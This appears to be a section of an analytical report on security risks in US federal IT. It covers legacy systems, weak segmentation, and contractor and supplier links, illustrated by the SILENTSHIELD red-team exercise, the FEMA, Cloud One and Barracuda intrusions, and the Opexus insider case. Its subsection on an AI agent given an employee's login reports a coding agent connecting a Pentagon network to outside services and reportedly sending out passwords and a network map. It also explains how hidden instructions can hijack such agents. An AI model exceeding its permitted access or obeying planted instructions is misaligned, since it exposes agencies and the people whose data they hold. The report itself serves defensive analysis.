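Other findings had little to do with age and could apply to a company with entirely new equipment. The organisation had poor barriers between its public-facing servers and its internal network, left private keys without passwords, and did not read some of its software's alerts.

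### Does obscurity protect old code?

The IRS still keeps taxpayers' records in the Individual Master File, a system established in 1970. David Hinchman of GAO said in the interview that WLRN carried that schools have not taught its programming language for decades, and that people who can maintain it are increasingly expensive to find. This scarcity may not protect the system, though it might seem that attackers would also struggle to find people who understand the code.

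The obscurity of old code was never a complete defence, because intruders can often use a system without understanding its code. An intruder with a tax official's credentials could read records through the same screens as the official. There may also be more credentials to steal when systems are old. IRS customer service staff have to log in to at least eight systems to find the information they need, according to Hinchman.

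AI weakens the argument further. Language models can read COBOL, assembly language and other old programming languages, so a shortage of human experts no longer limits how much old code an attacker can examine. In June 2026 CISA issued another directive, BOD 26-04, to set out which security updates agencies should install first. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on the number of flaws being found and to the shrinking time available to fix them.

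How a newly found flaw affects security depends on whether anyone can repair it. If an AI model finds a 20-year-old flaw in a supported product, the maker can issue a patch, and customers who install it are safer than before. If the product is no longer supported, the discovery gives attackers a way in. It also warns the owner, who can still shield or remove the system but has to do so without the maker's help.

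Keeping a government system's source code secret gives it some protection, because a model cannot examine the code until someone obtains a copy. The model can test the running system from outside, but each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice. The agency already has the code and can use AI to search it for flaws first. This helps only if the agency also has people who can safely fix the flaws it finds, and few people can do that for the oldest systems.

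### Age or neglect?

If age itself causes the danger, agencies should replace their oldest systems first. If the cause is poor upkeep, a new system in the same hands may soon be just as weak. GAO's figures for the 69 systems allow a rough comparison:

| Group | Systems | Known flaws that only modernisation can fix | Cannot adopt zero trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 years old | 51 | 15 (29%) | 17 (33%) |
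| 40 years or older | 17 | 3 (18%) | 6 (35%) |
| Fully supported | 49 | 10 (20%) | 12 (24%) |
| Some parts unsupported | 17 | 8 (47%) | 8 (47%) |

The first two rows of the table omit one system of unknown age, and the last two omit three systems whose support status was unknown. On these numbers, the oldest systems look no worse than the others, but those with unsupported parts look considerably worse. Only one of the 17 systems with unsupported parts was at least 40 years old. A very old program can run on a recent mainframe that the manufacturer still supports.

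How agencies chose the systems distorts the comparison by age. They could list a very old system for its age alone, but a ten-year-old system would usually need some other serious defect to be listed, which makes younger systems look worse than they generally are. The figures also count only flaws that agencies know about and reported, and few people may have looked for flaws in the most obscure code.

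The link with support is a little more convincing, because an agency could also name a system for its lack of support alone, which should make the difference look smaller. But the link is partly built into the measure, since modernisation is often the only way to fix flaws in a product whose maker no longer issues patches. The sample also has 17 unsupported systems, so a few different answers would change the percentages noticeably.

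Patching cannot fix every flaw in an old system. The Department of Energy told GAO that it installs the latest patches on its 25-year-old personnel system. The system still had known flaws that only modernisation could fix, and the department had reported that it was not mitigating them.

Old systems are also more likely to be neglected. As specialists retire and parts become scarce, upkeep gets more expensive, so managers have more reason to put it off, which might leave the systems insecure.

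New platforms get breached as well. The intrusions at Hugging Face, the Department of Agriculture and Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform, all involved modern services. In October 2025 CISA issued an emergency directive about flaws in devices made by F5, whose equipment manages network traffic, and the response extended to commercial cloud providers. FedRAMP (2025) told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if it had not posted or emailed a response. This was convenient for agencies, but a provider that had failed to check its equipment would have looked the same as one with no problem.

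Replacing a system can also create temporary openings. The old and new versions often run side by side, exchanging data and sharing service accounts. Until the old one shuts down, an intruder can try either system and may be able to move from one to the other. A project due to finish in 2035 could leave these connections in place for years. GAO reviewed 16 critical federal IT projects, most of them meant to replace or modernise legacy systems, and found many at high risk of security and privacy threats, technical trouble or budget overruns. These risks don't make it safer to keep an unsupported system indefinitely, but agencies should weigh them alongside the risks of the old system.

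A better test would compare systems of the same age that receive different levels of maintenance, and systems of different ages that receive the same level. It would need a random sample, since a list of each agency's worst systems has the distortion described above. It would also need to account for each system's connections, because an old system that has been cut off from its agency's network may be safer than a newer one that everyone can reach. Red teams could measure the outcome by attacking every system in the sample for the same length of time.

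End-of-support dates offer another way to test whether break-ins result from a device's age or from its lack of patches. A firewall's age barely changes when its maker ends support. If break-ins through that model rise sharply over the following months, while break-ins through equally old models that still have support do not, the loss of patches would more likely be the cause. If both rise at the same gradual rate, age would be the better explanation. CISA's device list already records end-of-support dates, so the agency would mainly need to match them with reports of break-ins.

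## How weak separation lets one breach spread

An unpatched firewall or web server can give an intruder a foothold, but how far the intruder gets depends on what separates that machine from the others. Organisations can block connections between two groups of machines, or give each group its own accounts so that a password from one does not work on the other. Many organisations use both methods but apply neither completely.

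### Common failures

In a flat network, almost any machine can connect to almost any other. Networks often end up this way because it saves work, since new applications can run immediately without anyone having to request a connection. But an intruder who breaks in can try a stolen password on every server in the organisation. Many organisations also let their servers connect freely to the internet, which gives an intruder a way to control those servers from outside and send data out.

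Administrators weaken separation when they leave their credentials in shared files or on ordinary machines, as with the old records server. An organisation can also give users administrator powers by mistake. Auditors found a severe case at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within the Department of Homeland Security. All of its more than 76,000 network users could use a highly privileged service account, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. Any of them could have changed other people's passwords, altered security settings or taken over accounts with access to sensitive data. A firewall between two CBP offices would have made little difference, because users in both offices had these powers.

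ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Finds CBP IT Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) reported that the auditors also found more than 100 paths by which users could gain administrator rights without permission, and that CBP had been slow to disable 20% of the sampled accounts of departed employees. CBP blamed human error and difficulty tracking changes to people's access. It has since revoked the excessive privileges it identified. Neither report mentions anyone misusing those privileges.

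Test systems are a security risk when they connect to production, the systems that do an organisation's real work. Developers want realistic tests, so they may copy real data into the test system, reuse a working password or leave a connection open to a live database. They also tend to protect the test system less, since nobody's work stops if it breaks. An intruder who enters the test system can follow the connection to the live one. An agent being tested could stray along the same route without breaking in, much as one model went from a practice form to the State Department's real visa website.

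Trust relationships make each organisation depend on its partner's passwords and monitoring, and they can also form chains. Suppose a tax agency accepts logins from a benefits agency, which accepts logins from a health agency. An intruder who starts at the health agency may be able to reach the tax agency, even though the tax agency never agreed to accept the health agency's logins.

Finally, organisations often manage many separate systems from one place. Software that installs updates on every server must be able to reach them all, and so must a cloud's control plane. An attacker who takes over this shared layer can bypass the barriers between the systems beneath it. Single sign-on, which lets people open many applications with one login, creates a similar risk. In October 2026 the group Distributed Denial of Secrets published records of more than 41,000 Homeland Security employees and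 contractors, which it said came through the department's Okta single sign-on service. MeriTalk's *DHS Breach and GSA Audit Highlight Risks to Personnel and Operations* notes that the group's claim is unconfirmed, and Okta said it had no evidence of a compromise of its own systems.

### The SILENTSHIELD exercise

In 2023 CISA's red team tested a large federal civilian agency in an exercise called SILENTSHIELD, which CISA described in advisory AA24-193A without naming the agency. The team imitated a hostile state for about five months without warning the agency's network defenders, then spent three months working with them.

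The team first found a public web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months, and used the flaw to take control of an application server behind the website. That server was one of a group running Solaris, an operating system used mainly on servers. CISA calls this group the Solaris enclave. The team promptly told its contacts at the agency about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly.

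On the application server, the team found old backup files that any user could read. One contained the scrambled password of a privileged service account, and the password was weak enough for the team to recover it. The Solaris servers had no central login system, but most of them had the same accounts with the same permissions, so this one account gave the team access to much of the enclave. The account gave the team no special rights on some servers, where the agency had changed its password. The team got around this by capturing the password of a second service account, which a security scanner used to log in to each machine and look for weaknesses. That password gave the team full control of the whole enclave.

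The team could now read sensitive databases, but it had no credentials that worked on the agency's Windows network, so it tried a separate way in. It sent deceptive emails to employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of the emails gave it access to a workstation.

Any ordinary user of the Windows network could read its directory and browse many of its file servers. The team found a file that a former employee had left in an open folder meant for IT staff. It contained readable passwords for several privileged service accounts. One account had administrator rights over the parent domain, the larger Windows network that included the agency's own. Another could administer most of the agency's servers. Nobody had changed either password in more than eight years.

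The agency did have some internal barriers. Its identity management system blocked several common ways of reusing stolen logins, but nobody had enrolled these two accounts in it. Administrators also had to work through "jump servers", machines set aside for managing other machines. Administrators of ordinary servers and administrators of the domain controller were supposed to use separate jump servers, but they sometimes shared. The team took over a shared jump server, waited for a domain administrator to log in, and used that person's session to enter the domain controller. From there it copied the credentials of every account in the domain. It then confirmed that it could reach several of the agency's most sensitive servers, none of which had noticeable extra protection.

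The agency's network also had trust relationships with several other federal organisations. At one of them, the team recovered the weak password of a service account, but the account had too few rights to take over another machine. That partner also had a trust relationship with a second partner, where a much more powerful service account had a weak password too. The team used this account to get onto a machine there. CISA says audits rarely test such routes, partly because different organisations own the networks and legal agreements hinder testing.

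When the team told the agency's security centre about the exercise, five months after it began, the centre did not appear to be investigating the intrusion. Security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, but staff did not always read its alerts. A Solaris administrator had spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the network without the centre knowing.

Of these boundaries, the one between Solaris and Windows held best, because the team at first lacked a working password. The agency's firewalls contributed little. Once the team had Windows credentials, it showed that it could cross between the two sides undetected, and CISA concluded that poor segmentation had let it move into, within and out of both. The team was also stopped on the Solaris servers where the agency had changed the passwords, and at the first partner, where its service account had limited rights. In each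 case the team got further by finding another credential.

The Solaris boundary was therefore difficult but not impossible for an intruder to cross. CISA thought a real attacker could probably have done it by using credentials stolen elsewhere or by guessing passwords for a long time, since several Windows service accounts had weak ones. An AI agent's persistence would help with the guessing.

A strict firewall between Solaris and Windows would have blocked that route, but it would not have protected the Windows network from the team, which entered it by email. To contain the team there, the agency needed barriers inside the Windows network, where internal servers could connect to almost any other machine, regardless of its purpose or location. Keeping domain administrators off the shared jump servers would have removed the route the team took to the domain controller. The password file might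 still have provided another route, because one of the accounts in it already had administrator rights over the parent domain.

The agency has since eliminated more than 30% of its service accounts as unnecessary, and it rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch.

### The FEMA intrusion of 2025

In the summer of 2025, an unidentified hacker exploited some of these weaknesses at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which, like CBP, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The intrusion began in FEMA's Region 6, which covers Arkansas, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas.

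On 22 June a hacker used stolen credentials to enter FEMA's network through Citrix remote-access software, according to an internal presentation described in Government Executive's *‘Widespread’ breach let hackers steal employee data from FEMA and CBP* (2025). Homeland Security knew about the breach by 7 July. A week later the hacker used a high-privilege account to move further through the network and get into Active Directory. From there the hacker stole information about FEMA and CBP employees, according to Insurance Journal's *FEMA, Customs and Border Protection Staff Data Stolen in Breach* (2025).

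FEMA disconnected the region's Citrix tool on 16 July and made employees use multi-factor authentication. By then the hacker no longer needed Citrix to get in, and investigators found that the hacker stayed in the network until 5 August.

The department's first public account was more reassuring. On 29 August, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem announced the firing of two dozen FEMA technology employees, including the agency's chief information officer. The department said a routine review had found the weakness and staff had dealt with it before anyone could take sensitive data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Noem terminates 24 FEMA workers for failing to address cyber vulnerabilities* (2025). Noem said in a statement that "no sensitive data was extracted from any DHS networks."

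The later internal assessment contradicts Noem's account. On 10 September, a department task force and FEMA officials confirmed that employee data had been stolen from both agencies. Lyngaas and Cohen compared the two accounts in *Hacker stole sensitive FEMA and border patrol data in months-long breach* and judged that Noem appeared to be talking about the same incident.

The internal assessment is much better evidence about the theft, because officials wrote it after further investigation and it contradicts what their own department had told the public. Noem may not have known about the theft on 29 August, twelve days before officials confirmed it. But the department was still cleaning up the intrusion, so it could justifiably say only that it had found no theft so far. CBP employees who believed the statement would have had no reason to watch for misuse of their details.

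The cause of the break-in is also less clear than the department suggested. It blamed FEMA's staff for, among other things, the lack of multi-factor authentication across the agency, but the internal presentation attributes the theft to a Citrix vulnerability. Government Executive identifies the suspected flaw as CitrixBleed 2.0, which can leak login credentials from a device's memory and let an attacker bypass multi-factor authentication. That would fit the report of stolen credentials, and it would mean that multi-factor authentication might not have kept the hacker out.

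It is also unclear whether the hacker entered CBP's network. Biometric Update's *Breach of FEMA CBP deepens concerns over national security vulnerabilities* describes an intrusion that spread to CBP and blames weak segmentation, among other problems. But the internal presentation places the stolen data on FEMA's Region 6 servers, and none of these reports describes a break-in at a CBP machine. FEMA may have held a copy of CBP's staff records. If so, even perfect separation between the two agencies' networks would not have protected those records, because they were already on FEMA's servers.

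It is also not publicly known how the hacker obtained the high-privilege account. Homeland Security's inspector general had earlier warned that FEMA and two other parts of the department had not taken all the steps needed to secure service accounts and check who had privileged access, according to HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components That Did Not Consistently Restrict Access*.

### The Cloud One breach

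Many more systems share the management layer of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. The Air Force started it in 2017 so that each program would not have to arrange its own computing. It uses the clouds of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2023 the platform's leaders wrote in FedScoop's *Cloud One* that it hosted about 100 applications. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract* later reported roughly 1,300 customers, the offices and programs that bought services through it. Their systems range from air-defence command to the medical records of military dogs.

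Sharing a platform has security benefits because its staff can set up protections once and every application inherits them. An officer quoted by Parks, in *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition*, said that an application could inherit 30 to 40% of its security package this way, and that a modernisation project would raise the share to 70 or 80%. Another officer claimed a "100% success rate" in protecting applications from adversaries.

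*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026), published by Reuters on 27 November 2026, reported that intruders had got into the platform. According to CBS News' *U.S. Air Force cloud platform breached by hackers, report says*, the Air Force would neither confirm nor deny this, so the details come from people who spoke anonymously, five of them to Reuters. The next day, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), gave a more reassuring account from an unnamed person.

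| Question | What anonymous sources said | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | ABC News' source put the entry in early 2026. Two of Stone and Satter's sources said the discovery came in the month or so before their report, during an upgrade. | The exact dates |
| How did the intruders get in? | One of Stone and Satter's sources said they used a software flaw to reach the control plane. | Which flaw it was, and what rights they gained |
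| What did they do? | The same source said they could in theory have checked the status of aircraft or followed shipments of spare parts. | Whether they did either, and whether they took any data |
| How serious was it? | One of Stone and Satter's sources called it "a big deal". ABC News' source considered it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical systems. | The full extent of the intrusion |
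| Who did it? | None of the sources named anyone. | The intruders' identity |

Both views of how serious the breach was may be partly true. Access to the control plane of such a large platform is dangerous even if the intruders did little with it. But the reassurance covers only classified and mission-critical systems. In DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that personnel and logistics data could also be valuable to an adversary.

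In a cloud, the barriers between applications are largely settings, so an intruder with full control-plane rights could remove them. An intruder who could only view the settings would be much less dangerous. The published accounts do not show which kind of access these intruders had, or whether it extended to all four companies' clouds.

The response was also disruptive, even though one source called the intrusion a nuisance. According to Stone and Satter's sources, the Air Force stopped moving back-office applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. Updates to the applications already there were also blocked, just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious software flaws. Air Force staff could not fix those flaws in their own applications, even ones the intruders had never touched. With separate platforms, the Air Force might have been able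 to freeze one and keep patching the rest.

Rajic and Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's former chief software officer, thought the hackers probably had not needed AI. Chaillan resigned in 2021 and has since criticised the service's upkeep of Cloud One. He said the service should be able to detect such an intrusion within minutes. In 2025, Cloud One hosted the database that Air Force security teams search for signs of hackers. If the database was still there when the hackers broke in, and they had sufficient access rights, they might have been able to tamper with evidence of their intrusion, though no source has said that they did.

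The intruders may also have been inside during a change of contractor. Leidos replaced SAIC as the main contractor in May 2026, under an order worth up to $454.9 million that covers the platform's architecture and common shared services, according to Washington Technology's *Leidos wins $455M Air Force cloud architecture job* (2025). If the intruders entered in early 2026, they probably arrived while SAIC was in charge. The intrusion was discovered several months after Leidos took over. The dates alone do not show that either company was at fault.

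## How contractors link federal and commercial systems

When an agency changes contractors, as the Air Force did at Cloud One, it has to give the new company accounts, keys and network connections and revoke the old company's. Each of these lets someone outside the government into a federal system, often from a computer that the agency does not own and cannot monitor. An intruder who takes over that computer or copies a key gets the contractor's access.

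Businesses have the same problem with their own suppliers. Barracuda, which monitors other organisations' systems for signs of attack, reported that 66% of the incidents it studied in 2025 involved a supplier or other third party, up from 45% in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding the same gaps in security programs* (2026). Barracuda sells protection against such incidents, and its figures come from its own customers, so they are weak evidence about federal agencies.

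### People who work on both sides

An engineer at a defence company may use the same laptop to answer commercial email and sign in to a military portal. If the browser saves both passwords, a criminal can steal them together with an infostealer, a malicious program that copies saved passwords and login tokens and sends them to whoever controls it. Victims usually install the infostealer themselves, mistaking it for something else, such as a game add-on.

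In February 2025 Hudson Rock, a security company, reported that infostealer malware had infected computers used by employees of Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Honeywell and other large defence contractors. Criminals were selling the stolen data for as little as $10 per computer, according to SC Media's *Infostealers target major US defense contractors, military personnel*. The data included logins that Army and Navy personnel used for email, remote access and procurement portals. SC Media describes some of those portals as classified, but a password alone would not let an outsider reach the isolated SIPRNet or JWICS networks.

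Hudson Rock's business is tracking infostealers, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its findings show that criminals had the passwords, but not that anyone used them to enter a military network. Some passwords had probably expired, and a system with multi-factor authentication would have rejected a password on its own. A stolen token can be more useful to a thief, because the system issued it after the employee had passed that check.

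Stolen passwords can also stay useful for a long time. Infosecurity Magazine's *MFA Failure Enables Infostealer Breach At 50 Enterprises* describes a later Hudson Rock investigation of a criminal known as Zestix, who used infostealer data to get into the file-sharing accounts of dozens of organisations. None of the organisations enforced multi-factor authentication on those accounts, and some of the passwords had been stolen years earlier and never changed.

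One victim was Intecro Robotics, a Turkish defence manufacturer, which lost over 11 gigabytes of military designs and other intellectual property. Another was Maida Health, a Brazilian company from which Zestix took more than two terabytes of health records relating to the country's military police. The police could not have prevented this theft by securing their own network, because a supplier held the records.

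An agency can weaken the link between federal and commercial systems by issuing contractors separate laptops and accounts for government work. Without them, an intruder who wants federal access can start with an employee's home computer. An AI agent can also test a long list of stolen logins for much less money than a person can.

### Keys and connections that suppliers hold

Some suppliers connect to their customers' computers through software such as remote-support tools, which let a technician see an employee's screen and control the machine. An intruder who takes over such a tool can do the same without any malicious software.

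BeyondTrust, which sells a remote-support tool, told the Treasury Department on 8 December 2024 that an intruder had obtained a key that secured the tool's cloud-based version. In a letter to Congress later that month, Treasury said the intruder had used the key to override the service's security, reach some employees' workstations and open unclassified documents. Treasury attributed the intrusion to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and China's government denied involvement.

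That one key created a route from the supplier to every workstation the tool could control. Stronger passwords for Treasury employees would not have closed this route, because the intruder did not need their passwords. Treasury learned of the theft from BeyondTrust, so its response depended on how quickly BeyondTrust noticed and reported it.

An intruder may also be able to exploit a company that only carries an agency's traffic. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on an unclassified system that holds surveillance records, including records of calls to and from people under investigation. The intruder had used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure to get past the FBI's network controls, according to Rescana's *FBI Pen Register and Trap and Trace System Breach* (2026).

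By early March the FBI had not said publicly how this worked. The intruder might have sent traffic through the provider so that it appeared to come from a trusted source, in which case the FBI would need to stop relying on the source of traffic to decide whether to trust it. Or the intruder might have used an existing connection between the provider and the FBI, in which case the FBI would need to restrict what that connection could reach. The FBI also had not named a culprit or confirmed that anyone took data. Rescana, which sells software for managing risks from suppliers, notes a resemblance to earlier Chinese operations but acknowledges that no direct technical evidence supports the link.

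A case at Barracuda is much better documented, because the company published a timeline. Kjoelen (2026) explains in *Forty-four hours* that Barracuda had given an outside AI company a cloud access key, a credential that lets a program use a cloud account. Barracuda never cancelled the key after the AI company finished its work. In October 2026 someone broke into the AI company's development systems and apparently found the key there.

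The intruder first used the key at 04:33 UTC on 1 November and within minutes was mapping what the key could open. Secrets stored in Barracuda's cloud accounts gave access to a data analytics system. That system led to a token for the company's source code, which led to groups of servers that run its applications. The next morning the intruder spent nearly four hours trying to extract more secrets from the system that builds Barracuda's software. When the recorded activity ended, less than two days after it began, the intruder had accessed about ten cloud accounts and left a way to return.

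Barracuda matched the activity to ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents plan and carry out security tests. Its evidence included the labels the intruder used, the order of the work and the routines for finding credentials. The match does not identify the attacker, since many groups use ARTEX. It also does not show how much a person directed the intrusion, because attackers who use the tool typically intervene at important moments.

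The intruder searched some servers for cryptocurrency wallets, but those servers had none. Kjoelen also thinks the intruder may have wanted credentials for AI services. Either motive would fit someone who had found a working key and was testing what it opened. A federal contractor could suffer the same kind of intrusion, and the intruder might reach an agency's data without having planned to attack the government.

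Barracuda had already described the danger of forgotten access in its report on 2025. In one case, attackers entered a company through a vendor account that nobody had deactivated, moved to an unprotected server and launched ransomware, as Help Net Security recounted in February 2026. Barracuda made much the same mistake with its own vendor, which suggests that agencies need a reliable way to cancel old access as well as warnings about it.

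### One supplier with many agencies' data

A supplier with many customers is an attractive target because one break-in may give access to all of them. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) mentions one such case, the compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. A supplier's own employees can do similar damage without breaking in. The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a company in Washington that provides software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores data for some of them.

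Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes they committed while working as federal contractors, including conspiring to hack into the State Department. Opexus hired them in 2023 and 2024 after seven-year background checks, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. A seven-year check in 2023 would reach back only to 2016, which may explain why Opexus missed the convictions, although an internet search for the brothers' names would have found them.

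On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint through the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's public portal, which Opexus maintained. Sohaib queried the database and sent him the password in plain text, and it was then used to open that person's email account, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The indictment alleged that Muneeb had also copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords to a computer he controlled, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. An insider at a contractor could therefore use a federal agency's database to get into the private email accounts of people who had filed complaints.

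Opexus discovered the convictions and fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February. It locked Sohaib out of its systems but forgot to disable Muneeb's account, as Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. Prosecutors said Muneeb was in the network five minutes after the firing. The brothers deleted about 96 databases of government information, including investigative files and records of Freedom of Information Act requests.

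The deletions took less than an hour according to the indictment, but several hours according to the Justice Department's account after the trial. Prosecutors said Muneeb also deleted a Homeland Security database, copied more than 1,800 files belonging to the employment commission and stole tax information on at least 450 people. CyberScoop reported that Opexus had helped its customers restore data. Opexus admitted that it had handled both the hiring and the firing badly, and it now checks ten years of an applicant's history.

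Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April 2026, but has since tried to withdraw the plea, according to Sims. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The Justice Department first gave 9 September as Sohaib's sentencing date, but its later case page lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December.

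AI had only a minor role, when Muneeb asked a chatbot how to cover his tracks after the deletions. But an AI agent with the same account could have sent the same commands and would have chosen each one faster. Opexus could have prevented the deletions by closing both accounts before the meeting. Requiring a second employee to approve large deletions would also have given it some protection if it forgot to close an account.

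A supplier can also expose many records by failing to install a patch. The FBI removed a contractor on 5 October 2026 after a failure to install a security patch exposed sensitive information about thousands of FBI employees. According to IBTimes UK, sources told Reuters that Accenture managed the platform, but the FBI did not publicly name the company or the contractor. The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have exploited the flaw.

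It is not obvious that agencies should avoid sharing suppliers. Suppose 45 agencies each use a different supplier, and each supplier has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. On average, 45 × 0.02 = 0.9 agencies are affected each year, and the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 60%. If all 45 use one supplier with the same 2% risk, and a breach affects every customer, the average is still 0.9, but each year there is a 98% chance that no agency is affected and a 2% chance that all 45 are.

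The 2% would probably change too. A large supplier can afford better security than a small one, which lowers the risk, but it also attracts more determined attackers. Agencies that share a supplier can limit the damage if the supplier keeps their data under separate accounts, so that no single employee can delete everything. They can also keep backups that the supplier's staff cannot reach.

### An AI agent with an employee's login

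An employee who gives an AI agent a work login can connect a commercial service to a government network without anyone else approving it. In the disputed Accenture case, the Claude Code agent on NIPRNet needed internet access for its coding work, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of WIRED's report. If the account is accurate, the agent used a valid login to link the Pentagon system to outside services, without the sponsor and formal approval that a contractor's network would need for such a link.

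Lending an employee's login to an agent gives the agent all of the employee's rights, including those it does not need for the task. The system may also record the agent's actions under the employee's name, which makes it harder for investigators to tell who did what. A separate account for the agent would solve part of this problem, because administrators could limit its rights and switch it off without locking out the employee.

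An attacker can also hijack a coding agent by hiding instructions in the web pages, documents and other people's code that it reads. If the agent follows them, the attacker can act through it with the employee's access. The website that reportedly received passwords from the Accenture employee's agent had a flaw that could allow this kind of attack. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards, had already flagged the site as high-risk. According to IBTimes UK, there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case.

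Matt Triner, founder of the consultancy Hunter Strategy, said the map of NIPRNet that the agent reportedly sent out could help an attacker identify important systems and see how they connect. An intruder with the map could skip much of the discovery stage, and one who also had the passwords might already have a foothold. The system also held controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts. The reports do not establish that the agent sent any of those files outside.

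Almost everything known about the case comes from WIRED's unnamed sources. Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same report, so they add little evidence. Accenture says an investigation cleared it but has not published the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators found no connection or found one they considered harmless.

The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in March 2026. WIRED placed the incident earlier in the year without giving exact dates, so the two months might have begun before the exclusion. According to TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'*, a source said that Accenture employees had not treated the discovery as urgent. Accenture told WIRED that it takes all concerns seriously.

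### What the rules require

FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal use, and the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks defence contractors' own systems. DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in many defence contracts, requires contractors to report certain incidents within 72 hours of discovering them.

| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that hold federal information | An agency's own choices about who gets an account, and contractors' work on the government's internal systems |
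| CMMC | Defence contractors' systems that hold controlled or other non-public contract information | Civilian agencies' contracts, and federal systems that a contractor operates for the government |
| The 72-hour clause | Qualifying incidents under defence contracts that contain it | Civilian agencies' contracts, and intrusions that nobody has discovered |

CMMC has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements for companies that hold ordinary contract information. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and has 110 requirements from a NIST standard. One requires companies to protect systems when employees leave or change jobs, which Opexus failed to do, although CMMC would not have applied to its work for civilian agencies. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for information that especially capable attackers are likely to want.

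The Pentagon is phasing in these requirements. In the first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, companies mostly assess themselves. The second phase, scheduled to start on 10 November 2026, requires an outside assessor for many contracts involving controlled information. Level 3 assessments by the government follow a year later, and the programme is due to reach all applicable contracts in November 2028. A company working under an older contract may not have to meet the requirements yet.

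Outside assessment is an improvement because a company has a reason to assess itself generously. But an assessor who visits every three years sees only how the company works at that time, so a key that a manager forgets to cancel the following month could keep working until the next visit. If WIRED's sources are right, a CMMC assessment would also have missed the central problem in the Accenture case, because the employee connected the agent to a Pentagon system and CMMC assesses contractors' own systems.

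It is also unclear whether the reporting clause applied. The clause covers incidents that affect a contractor's relevant systems, protected defence information or the contractor's ability to provide critical support to operations. The system belonged to the Pentagon but held controlled information. WIRED's sources said Accenture should have reported the incident but initially did not, while the company says it complied with its obligations. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has publicly established whether Accenture broke a reporting duty.

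Triner told WIRED that an incident like the one described would have to be reported, but that contractors can fear losing work if they disclose a breach. A contractor the size of Accenture, which has nearly $605 million in Pentagon contracts, could have a lot to lose. Under the clause, contractors decide whether an incident qualifies despite this conflict of interest, and the government may have no other way to find out about it.

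Even prompt reporting may come too late to stop a fast intruder. The recorded activity at Barracuda lasted about 43 hours, and Muneeb Akhter needed minutes to return to Opexus's network. The 72-hour reporting period also starts when the contractor discovers the incident, which may be long after it began. A report can still help investigators preserve evidence and warn other agencies, but the contractor has to contain the intrusion before filing one.

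### Faster fixes and smaller firms

In a July 2026 speech, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman demanded faster responses to AI attacks. He said some companies had objected to the programme's expectations for rapidly fixing known flaws that attackers can reach from the internet, arguing that they lacked the resources or the ability. Waterman told such companies "I don't want you in the FedRAMP marketplace", MeriTalk reported.

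Waterman is right that an intruder can exploit a flaw whatever a company's reasons for leaving it open. CISA's red team got in through such a flaw during the SILENTSHIELD exercise. An AI agent can search for these flaws continuously, so a delay in fixing them that once seemed acceptable now gives attackers far more chances to exploit them.

MeriTalk does not report the size of the objecting companies, but the objection is most persuasive for small ones. A firm with ten engineers may have nobody free to test a patch on a Sunday, and a rushed patch can break a service that an agency needs. Ted Miracco of the security company Approov told SC Media that smaller businesses also rely heavily on cloud services and outsourced technical support, which gives them more suppliers of their own to worry about.

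If FedRAMP excludes firms that cannot keep up, agencies may depend on fewer, larger suppliers, and one breach could affect more agencies. A small firm could instead run its product on a larger company's approved platform and leave much of the patching to that company. It would still have to fix flaws in its own code, and its connection to the larger company would also need protecting.

Faster patching would also leave many of the routes in this section open. It might have protected the FBI's employees in October 2026, but it would not have closed Muneeb Akhter's account, cancelled Barracuda's old key or stopped an employee from letting an AI agent use their login. Contractors have to keep track of who and what can sign in, as well as patch software.

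### Would agencies be safer without contractors?

Agencies could remove some of these links by doing more work themselves, but they often lack people with the necessary skills. For example, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon systems. ProPublica found that some of the American escorts who supervised them were former military personnel with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. One escort said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

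Ending that arrangement removed one danger but did not give the Pentagon the engineers' knowledge. An agency that takes over maintenance before training its own staff may leave more flaws unfixed. Even an agency that keeps its contractors needs some experts of its own to judge whether the contractors are doing the work safely.

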